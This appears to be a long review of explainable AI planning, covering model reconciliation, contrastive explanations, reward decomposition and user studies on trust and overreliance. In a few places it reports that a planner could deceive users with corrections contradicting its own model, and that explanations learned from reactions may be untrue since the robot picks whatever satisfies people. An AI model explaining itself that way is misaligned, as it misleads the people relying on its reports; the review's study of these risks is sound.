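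People normally leave things out when they explain something. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that doctors give patients less detail than they give other doctors, and that schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. A visitor who will never see the robot again needs to hear only about the locked door. Someone who gets parcels every evening will probably find out about the floor, so it is worth telling her about that too. Doing so also gives her another of the robot's assumptions to check.

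Corrections can concern what the robot can do as well as the state of the building. The main example in the 2017 paper is Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Its "tuck" action does both at once. The user knows of neither requirement, so when the robot plans to pick up a block, tuck, drive and put the block down, tucking looks like a wasted step. One correction is enough to justify it: driving requires a tucked arm. But suppose she then finds out that driving also requires a lowered torso. She still thinks of lowering the torso as a separate action, so the robot now seems to have forgotten something. A monotonic explanation takes two corrections, that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it. (Another pair would do as well: driving requires a tucked arm, and tucking lowers the torso.)

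### Searching for the corrections

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from *H* and tries single corrections, then pairs, then larger sets, until the robot's plan is the best one under the corrected model. In the route example, the search stops as soon as it tries the correction about the locked door. To save time, the program first tries corrections that concern actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the user expects.

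The search for a monotonic explanation works in the opposite direction, starting from *R* and finding the largest set of facts that the robot can safely leave out. B remains the best option if the robot leaves out the wet floor, but not if it leaves out the locked door or the slow door, so the program can skip every larger omission that includes either of those facts. The robot therefore omits only the wet floor and tells the user the rest.

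Each test requires solving a planning problem, and *n* differences between the models make 2ⁿ possible sets of corrections. Chakraborti and colleagues tried the search on standard test problems, creating the user's model by deleting parts of the robot's at random. On block-stacking problems with ten differences, complete explanations needed two or three corrections and monotonic ones needed three to five. On delivery problems with five differences, complete explanations needed four or five corrections, so the search spared the user at most one. Finding a minimally complete explanation for one block-stacking problem took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and 6,850 seconds, nearly two hours, when they differed in ten.

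They also tried an approximation that replaces the test for the best plan with faster checks, such as whether the plan would work in the corrected model and whether every action in it serves a purpose. On two of the delivery problems, it returned three corrections where a complete explanation needs five, so the user would still have thought another plan was better than the agent's.

### Testing the explanations on people

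A year later the same group tested the method with users. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), which shares its main title with the original paper, used an imaginary rescue operation. A robot is inside a damaged building, and its commander is outside with a map from before the disaster. Rubble has closed some paths and opened others.

In one experiment, participants played the robot and each justified 12 plans by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. Researchers asked 12 participants to show that their plan was correct and the best available, and most of them marked every difference between the maps. Another 10 were asked to do the same with as little information as possible, and most of them produced minimally complete explanations. So people can explain this way, but they seem to do it when asked to be brief rather than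 by habit. The maps were small, and nobody was in a hurry. Participants agreed more readily that corrections to the map were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written notes, and some compared their plan's cost with the cost of particular alternatives.

In the other experiment, 27 people played the commander on 12 maps. The robot proposed a route, and the player judged whether it was the best one or merely workable. Players gained 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could skip a map without losing points, or give up 5 points for an explanation, which appeared as corrections to their map. To discourage guessing, the researchers also threatened a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible route, although none of the routes were impossible.

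Players who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly gave the right answer. On maps where a plan patch could establish only that the route was passable, most players did not conclude that it was the best route. This suggests they were reasoning from the corrections and not just taking the robot's side. Most players also strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the study.

These results support the method for users who know less than the robot and have been told that their map may differ from the robot's. The robot's map was always right, so the experiment can't show how someone who knows better than the robot would respond. The researchers left out monotonic explanations, which they considered useful mainly in longer collaborations, where explaining one plan can undo the explanation of an earlier one. It's also unclear why the analysis of how often players asked for explanations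 uses 447 cases, when 27 players and 12 maps make 324.

*Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) is a larger study that tests the same kind of explanation, though it is not a replication. In it, 120 people, recruited online and split into three equal groups, chose routes for robots in six scenarios. One group got no explanation of the robot's recommended route. Another got model reconciliation explanations, for instance that the robot is wide, that a gap is narrow and that the robot can pass only through wide spaces. Three scenarios included a tempting route that the robot could not get through. People without an explanation chose it 45.8% of the time, and people with one chose it 24.2% of the time. The explanations evidently taught many people something about the robot, though about a quarter of their choices in these scenarios still failed.

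### Doing what the user expects instead

A robot can also avoid the need to explain by doing what the user expects. Planning researchers call a plan *explicable* if it is the best plan in the user's model, or close to it. In the route example, the explicable plan is route A, which takes the robot 15 seconds longer than B. But the user keeps her false belief about the doors. She expects the robot after 80 seconds and it arrives after 160, so the delay may surprise her instead of the route.

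The penalty can be much larger than 15 seconds. In the 2018 study, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Explicable plans needed no corrections but cost 16. *Balanced* plans cost 8.5 and needed one correction. Players asked about balanced plans roughly as often as about the robot's best plans, presumably because both looked wrong on the old map.

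*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for weighing the two strategies while the robot is still planning. The method treats telling the user something as an action with its own cost. The robot then looks for the combination of plan and corrections with the lowest total cost.

Suppose that telling the woman one fact counts as *c* seconds of delay. Taking B and mentioning the locked door then counts as 145 + *c* seconds, while taking A in silence counts as 160. The robot should take B and explain if *c* is below 15, and otherwise take A. If the explanation must be monotonic, the robot has to state two facts, so it should explain only if *c* is below 7.5.

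To find such solutions, the program tracks both the state of the world and the user's beliefs about it. Each statement in the user's model that the robot could correct has a switch, which an explanatory action flips. The robot may take an ordinary action only if the action is possible and the user, given the current switches, believes it is possible. Ordinary planning software can solve a problem in this form. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that finding a valid solution is in the same complexity class as ordinary planning.

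"Valid" means only that the user believes the plan will work. To ensure it also looks best to her, the program has to test each finished candidate against the alternatives in her corrected model. Even with this extra step, the method solved 39 of 75 test problems within the time limit, compared with 22 for an approximate version of the older approach, which searches through possible models directly. Most of the advantage came from one set of elevator problems, and the older approach did slightly better on a set where the models differed in fewer places.

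Ordinary actions can also change what the user believes. A person watching a robot open a door learns that the door was unlocked, so the robot doesn't need to tell her. Sreedharan and colleagues give an example in another rescue scenario, where most actions have a cost of 10, going through a door 20 and clearing rubble 50.

- When a message costs 1, the robot takes its best route and sends two messages, that one passage is clear and another is blocked.
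- When a message costs 100, it takes a longer route through a door that the commander believes to be locked. Opening the door corrects that belief for free, and the robot sends only the message about the blocked passage.
- When the plan no longer has to look best to the commander, and falling short only incurs a penalty, the robot takes the same longer route and sends no message.

With these costs, the first route costs 80 in actions and the second 100, counting a step that the printed plan skips. The robot should therefore change routes once a message costs more than 20. The designer sets the message cost, and a high one makes the robot take a costlier route to avoid sending messages. Sreedharan and colleagues also show that the designer can prevent this by keeping the total cost of all possible messages no higher than the difference in cost between the robot's best and second-best plans.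 The robot will then keep to its best plan and explain it as briefly as it can. In the route example, that difference is the 5 seconds between B and C.

### A user whose beliefs the robot doesn't know

All of these calculations depend on *H*. The 2017 paper assumed that the robot already has *H*, in the same format as its own model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that this is unrealistic for robots that help people in daily life, because a person would have to spell out an entire mental model for the robot.

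An explanation can fail when *H* is wrong. Suppose the woman has already seen the wet-floor sign and the robot doesn't know this. The robot tells her about the locked door, she works out that A takes 140 seconds and B 145, and she is still puzzled. The monotonic explanation would have succeeded, because it works no matter which of the robot's other facts she already knows. But it can still fail if she has a false belief that *H* leaves out. If she thinks C takes 100 seconds, she will expect the robot to take C even after hearing about both doors.

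In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (2020), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati survey several ways to explain a plan when the robot doesn't know the user's model. The robot can consider a set of models the user might have and look for corrections that work in all of them, which also lets it explain a plan to several people at once. It can estimate the user's model from the alternative she asks about, since a user who asks "Why not A?" presumably thinks A is possible. Or it can skip modelling the user and learn from people's reactions which pieces of information make a step acceptable. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that explanations of this last kind may not be true, because the robot selects whatever satisfies people.

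The 2026 work on assistive robots also avoids representing the user's model explicitly. It aims to reconcile the robot's and the user's beliefs about the world in general, not just to show that a plan is the best. That suits a home, where things move around and the user may not realise that the robot has never come across a particular object or action. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) instead uses the user's questions to add constraints to the planning problem. If the user asks for a plan that uses A, the planner makes one for them to compare with the robot's.

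### A user who can't work everything out

The original method also assumes that the user can find the best plan in any model as well as the planner can. This is reasonable with three routes and simple sums, but in a building full of corridors, a user may accept every correction and still not see what follows from them. Even with the small maps of the 2018 study, when the robot's route was already the best on the players' own map, they accepted a penalty to get an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to a scoring system that encouraged caution and partly to the effort of checking a route.

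Such a user needs help with the reasoning as well as the facts. The 2020 survey calls help with the reasoning *inference reconciliation*. Some programs simplify the model before explaining, by finding the least detailed version in which the user's alternative still fails. Others break the task into intermediate goals and point to one that the alternative can't reach.

How the robot presents the corrections also matters. The formal method treats two explanations of the same length as equally good, but in a study described in the survey, users valued such explanations differently. The method also ignores order because it treats the corrections as a set, but a listener hears them one at a time. In an example from *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020), Amy suggests a trip to some outlet shops. Monica replies that her car is ready and that the rain will stop soon, and only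 then mentions that it is a holiday and the shops are closed.

Zakershahrak and colleagues used explanations that people gave in a scavenger hunt to learn which orders of explanation people prefer, then checked the results in an escape-room task. The preferences depended heavily on how the listener's best plan changed during the explanation, which suggests that people replan as they listen. Explanations in the learned order led to better performance and less mental effort than two other methods.

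The route example shows why this could be so. If the robot mentions the locked door, then the wet floor, then the slow door, the user's best route changes from A to B, back to A, and to B again. If it gives her the same three facts but mentions the two doors first and the floor last, she changes her mind only once.

### No plan to explain

Sometimes the robot does nothing because it has found no workable plan, while the user believes she sees one. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, extends model reconciliation to this situation. A hybrid system combines separate steps, such as moving from one place to the next, with quantities that change continuously, such as battery charge. Most earlier work on model reconciliation dealt only with the steps.

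In Sarwar's main example, a warehouse robot has to carry a box across a floor divided into cells. Its battery holds 10 units. It uses 2 units in each cell, or 4 where oil has spilled. The destination is at least six cells away, so the robot has to recharge on the way. The user knows this and expects a route through the charging station, but she doesn't know about the oil or some of the obstacles.

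The program goes through the routes that she might expect, up to a fixed length, and checks each in up to three steps.

1. It follows the route on the robot's map and ignores the battery. If an obstacle blocks the way, the explanation names the obstacle.
2. It works out whether the battery would last if the user's own beliefs were correct. If it would not, the program drops the route, since she has no reason to expect it.
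3. It works out whether the battery would last according to the robot's model. If it would not, the program looks for an *irreducible infeasible set*, a group of conditions that can't all hold together but could if any one of them were absent. In the example, this set points to the oily cell.

Explaining why a single route fails took 0.2 seconds on average, but going through all the routes took 1,387 seconds, about 23 minutes. A user who asks about one route could therefore have her answer at once. A full explanation of why nothing works would also include many failures she had never thought of. The second step also assumes that the user does the battery arithmetic herself, so Sarwar's method still assumes a user who reasons perfectly.

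### Who arranged the environment

Model reconciliation normally changes the user's beliefs about the environment, but people can also change the environment itself. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) includes a method for designing surroundings in which a robot can more easily do what people expect. If the building's manager left the first door on A open after six, A would take the robot 100 seconds, so the robot would go the way the woman expects and its choice would need no explanation.

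People also arrange environments for their own purposes, and an explanation that covers only the robot's reasons can hide those purposes. Caglar and colleagues extend model reconciliation to include the environment's designer. In their user study, the designer wanted people to see advertisements. In one scenario, the robot starts facing left and boxes make the middle path too narrow for it, so its shortest route passes the ads. Telling the user that the robot is too wide for the gap accurately and fully explains its route, but not why the gap is narrow.

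Besides the usual corrections, Caglar and colleagues' explanation shows that every best plan in the present environment serves the designer's goal, and it identifies something the designer could have changed to allow a best plan that does not serve that goal. They expect an independent program working for the user to give this kind of explanation, since a designer may prefer to hide the arrangement. The designer's goal may therefore be only a hypothesis based on the robot's behaviour.

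The third group in their study heard about both the robot and the designer. In scenarios with two routes, they chose the route without ads only 18.3% of the time, even though watching the ads took longer and earned them nothing. People who had heard only about the robot chose it 55.8% of the time. Comments suggest that some participants took the designer's wish as part of their instructions, and Caglar and colleagues think a few extra seconds were too short a delay to make anyone resist. So correctly telling people whose interests a route served did not lead them to protect their own, at least when little was at stake.

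### An agent that may be wrong

In the original method, every correction moves the user's model towards the robot's. "Complete" and "monotonic" therefore describe how a plan looks in the corrected model, and an explanation can be complete even if the robot is wrong about the locked door. Requiring corrections to agree with the robot's model does keep the robot from lying. Chakraborti and colleagues note that a planner without this rule could deceive people with corrections that contradict its own model. Sarwar's warehouse program also assumes that the robot's model is complete and that only the user's model needs correcting.

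Chakraborti and colleagues foresaw that a user might dispute an explanation and that the robot might then update its own model, but their algorithms contain no such step. Zakershahrak and colleagues also note that an explanation may lead to an error report if the robot's model is wrong. Belle (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, includes such corrections in the theory. Belle uses a version of the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about actions, that separates what is true from what the agent knows, so it can describe an agent with incomplete knowledge or false beliefs. Reconciliation may then consist of the user correcting the agent's model or suggesting actions for its plan. For example, the user could close the gap herself by telling the robot, "they leave that door open now."

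## Answering why the agent did this and not what the user expected

Model reconciliation requires an estimate of what the user believes about the whole task, which an agent rarely has. The agent is more likely to know the action the user expected, called the *foil*, which is a single consequence of those beliefs. If the woman at the desk types "Why didn't you use the short corridor?", the robot learns that the foil is taking the short corridor, but not what she believes about doors or leaks. A *contrastive explanation* answers her by giving only what separates the decision from the foil.

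How an agent builds a contrastive explanation depends on how it makes decisions. A planner can work out a second plan that includes the action the user expected and compare the two plans. An agent with explicit beliefs and goals can go through its reasons and leave out those that aren't relevant to the choice. An agent that learned from rewards can compare the expected reward of each option.

### Finding the foil

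The user is the most reliable source for the foil, which is what she expected the agent to do. Winikoff recommends letting her state it in her question, as in "why did you do X instead of F?" But Riveiro and Thill (2021), in *That's (not) the output I expected!*, point out that users often don't state their expectations. The agent can then ask, which takes the user a little time.

Otherwise the agent has to infer the foil. This is easiest when few foils are possible, as in a system that follows if-then rules. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2024) distinguishes three situations that confuse users: the system did something else, it did nothing, or an error occurred. In each, the user expected some rule to take effect, so the system only has to search its rules for the foil. The hardest case is when the system did nothing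 because someone had deleted the rule. The user remembers the rule, but the system may no longer have a record of it. The paper leaves that case for future work.

An agent might also infer the foil from the user's behaviour. If the woman keeps looking at the short corridor on her screen, that is probably the route she had in mind. In *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies*, Riveiro (2024) lists a new project on predicting the foil with eye-tracking. She also leads a wider project to model people's expectations and fit explanations to them, with clinicians and teachers as test cases (Jönköping University, *How to Tailor Explanations from AI Systems to Users' Expectations*).

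The remaining option is to assume a foil that most people would share. An early paper, *Strategies for Generating Micro Explanations for Bayesian Belief Networks*, does this for programs that update probabilities as evidence comes in. It lists what a reader would normally expect, for instance that the program will consider an event more likely when the event's causes give it more support. This expectation can fail if a competing possibility gains even more support. If the result matches the expectation, the program gives a basic explanation. Otherwise, it looks for the cause of the mismatch and explains that. Assuming a foil requires nothing from the user, but if the assumption is wrong, the program answers a question she didn't ask.

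### Planning again with the foil forced in

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* proposes that a planner answer this question by adding what the user expected to its problem as a requirement, then comparing the new plan with its original plan.

In the building with three routes, suppose the woman asks why the robot took B instead of A. The planner finds the best plan that uses A. In that plan, the robot is delayed at both the locked door and the slow one, and arrives after 160 seconds, compared with 145 by B. The robot can answer that A would have taken 15 seconds longer.

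That answer alone won't satisfy her, because she believes that A is faster. The robot's totals contradict hers without showing why. She needs to see the steps of the second plan, where she will notice the wait at the locked door. The robot didn't have to know that she was unaware of the lock. In model reconciliation the program works out which fact she is missing, but here she finds it herself by reading the plan. This becomes tedious when the plan is long.

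Some details affect whether the comparison is fair.

- *The starting point.* The planner should start from the situation in which the robot made its decision. If the robot is already halfway along B, a plan that starts from there includes the cost of turning back, which makes A look worse than it was.
- *The wording of the requirement.* "Use the short corridor" may be too loose. A robot with several parcels could satisfy it by using the corridor on the way back to the post room, which isn't what she meant.
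- *A missing foil.* If she asks only "Why did you take the lift?", the planner can forbid the lift and compare its plan with the best one that avoids it.

The second plan can also be better than the first. This can't happen with a planner that guarantees the best plan, but many planners save time by returning one that is merely good. When the second plan is better, the user has found an improvement, and the robot should tell her. If no plan meets the requirement, the robot learns only that the foil is impossible. Finding out why takes further work, such as Sarwar's search for conditions that can't all hold at once.

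Like model reconciliation, the comparison relies on the robot's own model, which may be wrong about the locked door. But the wait is written out as a step, so the woman can at least see it and object to it.

### Dropping the reasons that don't bear on the choice

A belief-desire-intention agent stores its reasons in a form close to the one people use. Its program is a tree with a goal at the top, ways of achieving the goal below it, and actions at the bottom. Some branches list steps the agent must carry out, and others list alternatives, of which it picks one.

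In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. The kitchen has free, low-quality coffee, but the agent needs a staff card to get it, either its own or a colleague's. Ann's office has decent free coffee if Ann is in. The shop has good but expensive coffee. The agent fetches its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen. Ann was out, but the agent had money and could have borrowed a colleague's card.

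If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card, an earlier method by Winikoff and colleagues gives six reasons:

- it wanted kitchen coffee
- it had its own card
- a staff card was available
- Ann was not in her office
- it prefers its own card to a colleague's
- it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee

If a user asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, Winikoff's new method shortens the answer to two reasons. The agent had its own card, and it prefers to use that one.

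The method uses the question to filter the reasons. It finds the point in the tree where the agent's action and the foil diverge, then goes through the reasons by type.

1. *Goals.* It drops every goal that the action and the foil both serve. Wanting kitchen coffee is a reason to fetch either card, so it can't explain the choice between them.
2. *Beliefs.* It keeps the conditions for the action itself and drops the conditions for earlier actions. By asking about this action, the user implies that it was the first one she didn't expect. Winikoff bases this on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation. The method also drops conditions attached to goals that both options serve.
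3. *Preferences and unavailable alternatives.* It keeps those that belong to the choice between the action and the foil, or to a later choice on the branch the agent took. It drops those that belong to earlier choices.

How much this shortens the answer depends on which option the person expected. If they expected the agent to go to the shop, the two options split at the top of the tree, and all six reasons remain under the same rules. The answer then includes Ann's absence and the preference between cards, though neither helps explain why the agent didn't go to the shop.

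When the user doesn't state a foil, the method considers every action that could have started a different branch. It keeps any reason that it would keep for at least one of these foils. This avoids guessing the wrong foil, but the explanation may end up no shorter. In the coffee example, going to the shop is one of the possible foils, so the answer to a plain "why?" goes back to six reasons.

Winikoff compared the lengths of full and contrastive explanations for every action and every valid foil in 1,000 randomly generated trees, each with at least 20 nodes. Once full explanations had more than about ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive explanations stayed roughly constant even as the full explanations got longer. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter on two trees from a programming competition, for an elevator controller and a logistics application. In the random trees,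 the program always had a specific foil, so the results don't show how much shorter an answer would be when the user leaves the foil unstated.

### Comparing expected rewards part by part

Some agents have neither a plan nor a list of reasons. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns a *policy*, a rule for which action to take in each situation. Many agents learn a *Q-value* for each action, an estimate of the total reward from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. A robot's Q-values may show that it rates waiting above crossing a lobby, but a single number for each action doesn't explain why.

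Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed splitting the reward into parts that mean something to people. The agent learns a separate value Q*c*(*s*, *a*) for each part *c*, situation *s* and action *a*, and these values add up to the ordinary Q-value. To explain why the agent preferred action *a* to a foil *f*, the program subtracts one set of values from the other:

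Δ*c* = Q*c*(*s*, *a*) − Q*c*(*s*, *f*)

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the resulting list a *reward difference explanation*. A positive difference is a reason for the action, and a negative one is a reason for the foil.

Suppose a robot waits for a lobby to clear, and the user expected it to cross. These are the differences in the robot's expected reward:

| Part of the reward | Waiting minus crossing |
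|---|---|
| Time | −10 |
| Battery | −5 |
| Collision risk | +12 |
| Disturbance to people | +8 |
| Wear | +3 |
| Total | +8 |

The signs refer to reward, so +12 for collision risk means that waiting is safer. Five parts are easy to read, but some agents' rewards have many more. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention a program for the video game Dota 2 whose reward had over ten. They therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which takes three steps to find.

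1. *Add up the disadvantages.* Waiting loses 10 on time and 5 on battery, a total of 15.
2. *Find the fewest advantages that outweigh them.* The program starts with the largest. Collision risk gives 12, which is too little, and adding disturbance brings the sum to 20. Collision risk and wear would come to exactly 15, but the sum has to exceed the disadvantages, so that pair fails.
3. *Find the fewest disadvantages that make all of those advantages necessary.* Without disturbance, the smaller of the two, the robot would have only 12 in favour of waiting. Time alone is 10, which doesn't exceed 12, so the program needs both time and battery.

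The smallest sufficient set of reasons for waiting is therefore collision risk and disturbance. With the disadvantages included, the robot could say, "Waiting takes longer and uses more battery, but if I crossed now I might hit someone, and I would be in people's way." This leaves out only wear, so it is not much shorter than a full explanation. The robot could give just the two advantages, but then a user in a hurry wouldn't learn that it had considered the delay.

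The foil in this method is only a single action, because the Q-value of crossing assumes that the robot crosses and then goes back to its own policy. If the user expected an entirely different route, comparing single actions won't show her how that route would have turned out. A second plan from a planner would suit her question better.

The separate values also have to describe what the agent will really do. An older training method called HRA learns each part as if the agent were going to pursue that part alone. When Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure, the agent stopped in the cell just below the treasure and kept pushing against a wall until time ran out. It expected to collect some gold as well as the treasure if it didn't end the game by stepping up, but it never went to get the gold. An explanation based on these values would mislead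 the user about what the agent was going to do.

Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every part using the action the agent would choose when it considers all parts together. They prove that the parts then converge to the correct values if the agent stores them in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in the grid world their networks came very close to the correct values.

Accurate values can still be surprising. In a simulated moon landing, the minimal explanation showed that an agent near the ground fired its engine mostly in response to its speed and its distance from the landing pad, whereas one would expect it to do so mainly to avoid a crash. The environment's designers had added extra rewards based on speed and distance, called *shaping rewards*, to guide learning.

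Juozapaitis and colleagues demonstrated the method for reinforcement-learning specialists and left its use with non-experts to a separate study. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several later projects that combine split rewards with other kinds of explanation. Ordinary users would need the numbers translated into something they can check. The woman at the desk can't test a value of +12 for collision risk, but if the robot adds that a crowd is crossing the lobby, she can look to see whether that's true.

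### Testing contrastive explanations on people

Winikoff also tested his explanations in an online survey. He received 161 responses and kept 104 after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Each participant read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones, and the third got none. At the end, everyone saw both kinds of explanation for each scenario and chose between them.

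| What the system did | Its contrastive explanation | Which explanation people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| The robot took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients were at home | Contrastive |
| The robot mixed them by hand | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| The robot flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Full |
| The drone, low on battery, headed for a charging station | It did this instead of charging because it wasn't at the station | Full |
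| The drone handed over supplies | It had reached the responder with supplies it had not yet delivered | No significant preference |
| The drone headed for the depot | It wasn't holding the supplies and wasn't at the depot | No significant preference, with opinion split |

The two groups that received explanations didn't differ significantly in how they rated the explanations' quality or level of detail, but people given contrastive explanations trusted the pancake robot and the drone more than people given full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (p = 0.009), and median trust in the drone was 3.67 and 3.17 (p = 0.042). People with contrastive explanations were also more confident that the system had acted correctly in the first two scenarios, and felt they understood it better in the second. Some of these results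 are fragile, since Winikoff ran many tests and describes correcting for this only in the comparisons among all three groups.

The group without explanations gave median trust ratings of 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, higher than the group with full explanations. The difference wasn't statistically significant, although Winikoff concludes in his discussion that full explanations reduced trust. In the third and fourth scenarios, people who got a full explanation were significantly less likely than people who got none to believe the system had done the right thing (p = 0.010 and p = 0.012). Contrastive explanations didn't differ significantly from no explanation on either measure.

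Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complicated. He cites a study in which Kaptein and colleagues found that explanations made users of a health app for children with diabetes less likely to follow its recommendations. They thought the cause might have been telling people what they already knew. That could apply here too, since one full explanation includes the fact that a robot making pancakes wants to make pancakes.

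Some of the full explanations also seem to contain mistakes. In the last two scenarios, the drone's task is to deliver supplies, but its full explanation mentions a task to guide a responder. The contrastive versions leave that statement out, so the difference in trust in the drone may be partly due to accuracy as well as length.

### When the foil is wrong

Winikoff thinks a mismatched foil may explain why people preferred the full explanation in the third scenario. The program had assumed that the alternative to flipping the pancake with a spatula was tossing it in the air. Having a spatula separates these two options, so the program kept that reason and dropped the fact that the first side was ready. But a participant may never have thought of tossing the pancake. If she was wondering why the robot flipped it at that moment, the program had removed the reason she needed.

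The fourth scenario seems to have the same problem, although Winikoff doesn't discuss it. The drone had accepted a request to guide a responder, then headed to a charging station. Most people would presumably ask why it wasn't guiding the responder, and the answer is that its battery was low. The program used charging as the foil, so the drone explained only that it couldn't charge yet because it wasn't at the station. The statistical evidence that people preferred the full explanation was strongest in this scenario.

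Winikoff didn't ask participants what they had expected, so his account remains a plausible guess. It still points to a weakness of all three methods. The more closely an answer matches one foil, the less useful it is for others. A full explanation wastes the user's time but probably includes the reason she wants, whereas a contrastive explanation with the wrong foil can be accurate and still leave that reason out.

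An agent that has guessed the foil should therefore mention it. A user who hears only "I have a spatula" can't tell what the robot was comparing, but if it says "I used the spatula instead of tossing the pancake because I have one," she can see that it misunderstood her question and say what she meant.

### Whether surprised users want a contrast

Most of Winikoff's scenarios involved unsurprising behaviour, such as a robot taking ingredients from a cupboard, so the survey mainly shows how people respond to explanations of ordinary behaviour. Riveiro and Thill tested surprise directly in two studies of a program that sorts texts into categories.

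In the 2021 study, 181 people saw the program's outputs with either a *factual* explanation, which gave the reason for the category the program chose, or a *counterfactual* one, which gave the reason it chose that category instead of another. The counterfactual explanations are contrastive in the sense used here. Riveiro and Thill predicted that factual explanations would suit people whose expectations the program had met, and that counterfactual ones would suit people it had surprised.

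The first half of the prediction held. When the output didn't match expectations, neither kind of explanation seemed appropriate, although the counterfactual ones appeared to contain some of what people needed. Riveiro and Thill found this surprising given the research on how people explain things to one another. They concluded that knowing what the user expected helps a system decide when to give a factual explanation, but isn't enough to produce a good explanation when the output is unexpected.

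*The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* (2022) reports a study of what explanations people would want. One group chose from a list of explanation types, and another answered in their own words. When the output matched expectations, most people wanted no explanation, and the rest wanted a factual one. When it didn't match, people who chose from the list agreed less with one another. The free-text answers slightly favoured a *mechanistic* explanation, which describes how the program's internal workings led to the output.

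Riveiro's slides on the study list five possibilities: factual, counterfactual, hybrid, other information and no explanation. The list has no separate entry for mechanistic explanations, which may be one reason they stood out more when people wrote freely. Riveiro suggests that people may first want to learn how a system works, and find contrasts more useful once they know the basics.

Another reason may be that the surprised users were right. In her slides on the 2021 study, Riveiro words the second prediction as one about *incorrect* outputs. If a program files an article about an election under sport, a user can see that the category is wrong. Telling her why it chose sport instead of politics may sound like a defence of the mistake. She might reasonably want to know what went wrong in the program and whether it will happen again.

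These studies therefore don't show that contrastive explanations fail when a surprising decision is correct, as when the robot avoids a locked door. A text classifier also has no goals or plans, so people may learn less from a contrast between two categories than from one between two routes. Winikoff reports that, in autonomous driving, Omeiza and colleagues found that contrastive explanations improved understanding no more than ordinary "why" explanations did, but helped people judge who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

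Together, the studies support using the contrast as a first answer more than as the whole explanation. If the woman asks why the robot didn't use the short corridor, "the door on that route is locked" is brief and answers her question. If she replies that the door is open, comparing the routes again won't help her, because she will want to know where the robot got its information.

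## Making an error by the agent visible

Suppose the woman at the desk is right that the first door on route A is open. The robot's map lists it as locked after six, but someone has left it open tonight. Route A therefore takes 100 seconds, including the delay at the slow second door, and route B takes 145. The robot still adds a 60-second wait to its estimate for A, so it takes B and delivers the parcel 45 seconds later than it could have. The woman expected the faster route, although she had both times wrong.

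If the user asks why the robot didn't take route A, it could answer, "B is fastest tonight." That might be true for reasons she doesn't know about, and she would have to time both routes to test it. If it answers, "The door on A is locked," and she came in that way at half past six, she knows that the robot is wrong and which of its beliefs is false. As with the water leak, a premise she can check serves both aims, because if the door really is locked, the answer gives her the fact she was missing.

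### Which premises to state

A true, checkable explanation can still hide the agent's error. Suppose the first door is locked after all, but a technician has fixed the slow one and the robot's map doesn't show the repair. A now takes 140 seconds and B 145, so the robot should have used A. "The door on A is locked" is still the shortest complete explanation in the sense of model reconciliation. She phones reception, confirms that the door is locked, and accepts the wrong route.

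To avoid this, the robot should state every premise that would change its choice if false. Its own model gives 160 seconds for A and 145 for B. A would take 100 seconds without the lock and 140 without the slow door, so the choice depends on both premises. B would take 120 seconds without the wet floor and still be best, so the robot can leave that premise out.

The two doors also make up the monotonic explanation of this route. In general, a monotonic explanation includes each fact whose falsity would overturn the plan, as long as the robot is right that the user doesn't already believe it. If the explanation omitted such a fact, she could learn everything else the robot believes and still find another plan better, which the definition of a monotonic explanation rules out.

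Finding a false premise doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. If the first door is open but a trolley blocks the corridor behind it, B is still the better route. The safest response is usually to give the robot the correction and let it plan again. Here, once she tells it that the door is open, it estimates 100 seconds for A and switches to that route.

### Whether people bother to check

A user who could check a premise may still not do so. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the ease of agreeing. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people have little reason to check it. The researchers think this is why many earlier experiments found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance. In one such experiment, people estimated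 the calories in a photographed meal, and checking the AI's list of ingredients was about as hard as making the estimate.

One experiment used mazes with four possible exits, only one of which connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

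The first study had 340 participants. Among people who saw only the suggestion, overreliance was higher on medium-sized mazes than on small ones. The highlighted path made no notable difference on either size, although the researchers had expected it to help with the medium ones. It did reduce overreliance on the largest mazes, which measured 50 squares by 50. Across all five studies, with 731 participants, overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to check and when a correct answer earned more money. A highlighted path, for instance, is easier to check than a written list of moves.

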